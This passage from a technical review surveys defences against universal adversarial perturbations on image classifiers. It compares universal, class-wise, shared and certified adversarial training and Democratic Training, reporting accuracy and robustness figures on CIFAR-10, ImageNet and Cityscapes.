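On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 10 levels, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. A universally trained ResNet-101 reached 74.4% under attack, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary one. Shafahi and colleagues report no instance-specific results on ImageNet because, they say, no ImageNet network could resist untargeted instance-specific perturbations of that size. Their evidence on cross-protection therefore comes only from CIFAR-10.

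### One perturbation for each class

A single universal perturbation does not affect all classes equally. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that one perturbation lowered accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class except "bird". They therefore trained networks against a separate perturbation for each class. An attacker would have to know an image's class to choose the right perturbation, so couldn't use them as intended, but they make the training more varied.

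| CIFAR-10 network and training | Clean | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-18, universal | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-18, class-wise | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| Wide-ResNet, PGD | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, universal | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| Wide-ResNet, class-wise | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Benz and colleagues describe PGD training as giving the least robustness to universal perturbations, which is true if robustness is measured by the accuracy that remains under attack. But PGD training loses much less accuracy to the attack than universal training does, on both networks and also on CIFAR-100. They report no instance-specific attacks, so it is unclear whether the class-wise patterns improved resistance to those.

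### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen vary the number of images that share a perturbation. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), they split each training batch into groups of $s$ images, which they call heaps, and use PGD to compute one perturbation per heap. The corresponding risk, or expected loss, is

$$\rho^{(s)}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{heaps}}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}L\big(f(x_i+\xi),y_i\big)\Big],$$

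and training minimises $\sigma\rho^{(s)}+(1-\sigma)\rho_{\text{clean}}$, where $\rho_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected loss on clean images and $\sigma$ sets the weight of the attack.

With $s=1$ this is ordinary adversarial training. If two heaps merge into one, any perturbation for the merged heap was already available to each of them, so the risk can only fall or stay the same:

$$\rho^{(1)}\ge\rho^{(2)}\ge\rho^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge\rho_{\text{uni}},$$

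where $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ is the risk under the best universal perturbation. Larger heaps thus bring training closer to the universal problem without taking more time per batch. To keep a shared perturbation from concentrating on a few images, Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss once the network's confidence in the correct class has fallen to 20%.

Robustness here is the size of the smallest universal perturbation found that makes the network misclassify 75% of images, so a larger value means a more robust network. The table compares settings with similar clean accuracy.

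| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal perturbation, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, one image per perturbation | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 images per perturbation | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, no attack | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, one image per perturbation | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, 32 images per perturbation | 72.7% | 25.6 |

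Ordinary adversarial training provides most of the protection. Sharing perturbations improves on it somewhat, but the two methods are practically equal at about 75% clean accuracy on the ImageNet classes.

Only the experiment on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, also measures robustness to instance-specific perturbations. The network labels each pixel with a class such as road or pedestrian. A targeted attack succeeds if at least 95% of the pixel labels match those of a different, fixed scene. Mummadi and colleagues chose training settings that gave the two hardened networks similar performance on clean images.

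| Smallest successful perturbation found, in levels | No attack in training | One image per perturbation | Five images per perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, instance-specific | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Targeted, universal | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Untargeted, universal | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |

Ordinary adversarial training increased robustness to targeted perturbations about fourfold for instance-specific ones and about threefold for universal ones. Shared training increased it about twofold and sixfold, respectively. So shared training protected against instance-specific perturbations, but much less than against universal ones.

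The two hardened networks differed in more than the number of images per perturbation. Shared training used a limit of 30 levels, while ordinary adversarial training used a limit of 8, and the weight $\sigma$ also differed. The evaluation of universal perturbations used only 16 test images. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of robustness can change by different amounts, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from sharing perturbations across images.

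Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to how each perturbation can change an image. In their example, the instance-specific perturbation adds vegetation from the target scene and also weakens existing edges, such as those of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't erase a particular windowsill, because the same perturbation is added to every image and the windowsill's position varies. It adds stronger patterns of the target scene instead. Shared training would then teach the network mainly to resist added structure.

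This difference in how the perturbations work is real, but it follows from the constraint that one pattern has to work on all images, and it doesn't require separate sets of features. It also suggests how a counter-perturbation could work, because a perturbation that can weaken the edges of a windowsill might also weaken a universal pattern already in the image. Mummadi and colleagues did not test this.

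### Training on perturbations made for other images

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, use the same constraint to train networks with provable guarantees. They call a perturbation $k$-common if it fools the network on at least $k$ images. Let $\mathcal{E}(k)$ be the average loss when each image gets its worst $k$-common perturbation. If the best universal perturbation fools $k^*$ images, then

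$$\text{universal loss}\ \le\ \mathcal{E}(k^*)\ \le\ \mathcal{E}(k^*-1)\ \le\ \dots\ \le\ \mathcal{E}(1).$$

Training against instance-specific perturbations corresponds to $\mathcal{E}(1)$, the loosest of these bounds. It trains the network to resist perturbations that work on only one image, which lowers its accuracy and isn't needed against a universal attack.

CITRUS, a training method, computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, then trains the network on each image using only the perturbations computed for the other images. It also checks a small box of nearby perturbations by tracking the lowest and highest values each unit in the network can take.

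CITRUS improves clean accuracy by up to 10.3% over earlier certified training methods. Xu and Singh could prove robustness to universal perturbations on 35.62% of inputs for a network trained with CITRUS, and on 1.51% for one trained with universal adversarial training. The second network may be robust on more inputs than that, since a network can resist an attack without anyone being able to prove it.

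### How universal perturbations look on hardened networks

Descriptions of universal perturbations computed on hardened networks seem to conflict. Shafahi and colleagues found geometric shapes and checkerboards in the patterns for ordinary networks, but little structure in those for hardened ones. Mummadi and colleagues report almost the opposite on CIFAR-10, where patterns for the ordinary network resemble fine noise, while those for strongly hardened networks are structured and even object-like. Benz and colleagues describe a change from repeating patterns on ordinary networks to locally smoother ones on hardened networks.

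The sizes of the perturbations probably explain much of the disagreement. Shafahi and colleagues limited perturbations to 8 or 10 levels, a size at which a perturbation for a robust network mostly fails. Mummadi and colleagues enlarged each pattern until it fooled the network on 75% of images, so the patterns they show are much stronger. Park and colleagues also had to compute a new, much larger perturbation on their adversarially trained network to make it react.

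How the patterns look also depends on the training method. On the ImageNet classes, patterns for networks with ordinary adversarial training still looked like fine noise, while those for networks with shared training became smoother as the training limit rose. On Cityscapes, the targeted pattern for the shared-training network clearly showed parts of the target scene.

These visible patterns are poor evidence about the faint ones that fool ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the largest patterns dominate because they hide the image so completely that a person couldn't recognise a cat in it either.

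Adversarial training also changes the labels that untargeted patterns produce. The ordinary ImageNet network assigned nearly all perturbed images to one wrong class, while the hardened networks spread them over many classes. Adversarial training thus seems to weaken the features that let one pattern push images into a single class. Jetley and colleagues claim that the directions in which a network is vulnerable are also the ones useful for classification, and Mummadi and colleagues suggest re-examining this claim on hardened networks.

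### Democratic Training and hidden-layer entropy

Bing Sun, Jun Sun and Wei Zhao looked for signs of dominance inside the network. Their method, introduced in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measures how evenly a hidden layer's activity is spread over its units. If the units have activations $a_1,\dots,a_d$, the softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy of the shares is

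$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{d}p_k\log p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

For four equally active units, $H$ is 1.39. If one unit has an activation of 5 and the others 1, it falls to 0.26.

Sun and colleagues computed targeted universal perturbations with the method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues. They then compared entropy across the network's layers for clean images, perturbed images and the perturbation alone. In the early layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the middle layers, entropy fell for some perturbed images. In the deepest layers, it was clearly lower for perturbed images than for clean ones, and it closely followed the entropy of the perturbation alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that a few features of the perturbation dominate the prediction.

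Their defence retrains the network on images with artificially low entropy:

1. Take clean images from a small set, at most 5% of the training data.
2. Alter each image in small steps, within a fixed limit, to lower the entropy of a late layer.
3. Update the weights so that the network classifies both the clean and the altered images correctly.

Democratic Training never computes a universal perturbation. It trains on images altered by perturbations fitted to each image, though these are meant to lower entropy rather than change the label. It is therefore another case in which training on instance-specific perturbations protects against universal ones.

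The table gives averages over six or seven networks. The targeted rows report attack success rates, and the untargeted row reports the fooling ratio.

| Universal perturbation | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, Zhang and colleagues' method | 79.4% | 2.8% |
| Targeted, SGA | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Targeted, GAP | 63.2% | 2.5% |
| Untargeted, Zhang and colleagues' method | 90.7% | 30.0% |

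Under the main targeted attack, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. The 2.8% figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacker had computed those patterns on the network before retraining. New patterns computed on the retrained networks succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the most vulnerable network.

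Sun and colleagues also tested TRADES, a form of adversarial training with instance-specific perturbations, which reduced the targeted success rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Fine-tuning with ordinary untargeted PGD perturbations, on the same small set of images, left the success rate at 45.5%. Protection against universal perturbations evidently depends on how well the network learns to resist instance-specific ones.

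### Does low entropy mean that a few features dominate?

The entropy of perturbed images is lower than that of clean images and close to that of the perturbation alone. Both results fit the dominance account, but they don't establish that only a few features are responsible, because entropy can't distinguish one dominant feature from hundreds. For ResNet-50, the average entropy was 7.1 for clean images and 5.62 for perturbed ones. The network's last pooling layer has 2,048 units, and with natural logarithms, an entropy of 5.62 could mean that about 276 units share all the weight equally. A single unit with an activation of 7 and every other unit at zero would give almost the same value.

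Low entropy is also unnecessary for a successful attack. Sun and colleagues added a term to the attacker's objective that keeps entropy high. One resulting perturbation had an average entropy of 7.07, which is practically normal, and succeeded on 75.9% of images, compared with 76.4% without the term. Democratic Training reduced this success rate to less than 1% as well. The defence was designed to remove low entropy but also works against perturbations that don't cause it, so it must change the network in some more general way.

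For an untargeted perturbation on VGG-19, Sun and colleagues found no clear separation between the entropy of clean and perturbed images, although the perturbation fooled the network on 94.3% of the images. Untargeted perturbations were also less dominant than targeted ones in the logit correlations. The entropy results support dominance for ordinary targeted perturbations, but they don't explain how universal perturbations work in general.

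Sun and colleagues tested only universal attacks. A comparison with targeted instance-specific perturbations, which can also make a network very confident of a wrong class, would help to interpret the drop in the entropy of deep layers. If these perturbations lowered entropy by as much, the drop would be a sign of confidence in the target class rather than of anything particular to universal perturbations.

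### Measuring what universal training changes

Recent work on defences has not established how far protection against one kind of attack extends to the other. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* tests its defence against five attacks, including the original universal algorithm. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy under attack, averaged over eleven encoders, from 22.4% to 78.3%. But that comparison gives only one figure per encoder, so it doesn't separate universal from instance-specific attacks.

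A better test would examine why a hardened network resists universal perturbations. The two universally trained CIFAR-10 networks would suit this test because they resist universal perturbations almost equally but differ greatly under PGD. For each network, one could compute the shortest perturbation that changes each image's label, then compare the lengths and directions with those for an ordinary network. If the lengths stayed the same but the directions became less alike, training would have made images share fewer vulnerable directions without making any image harder to fool. If the lengths increased, the network would also have become less sensitive to features that instance-specific perturbations exploit.
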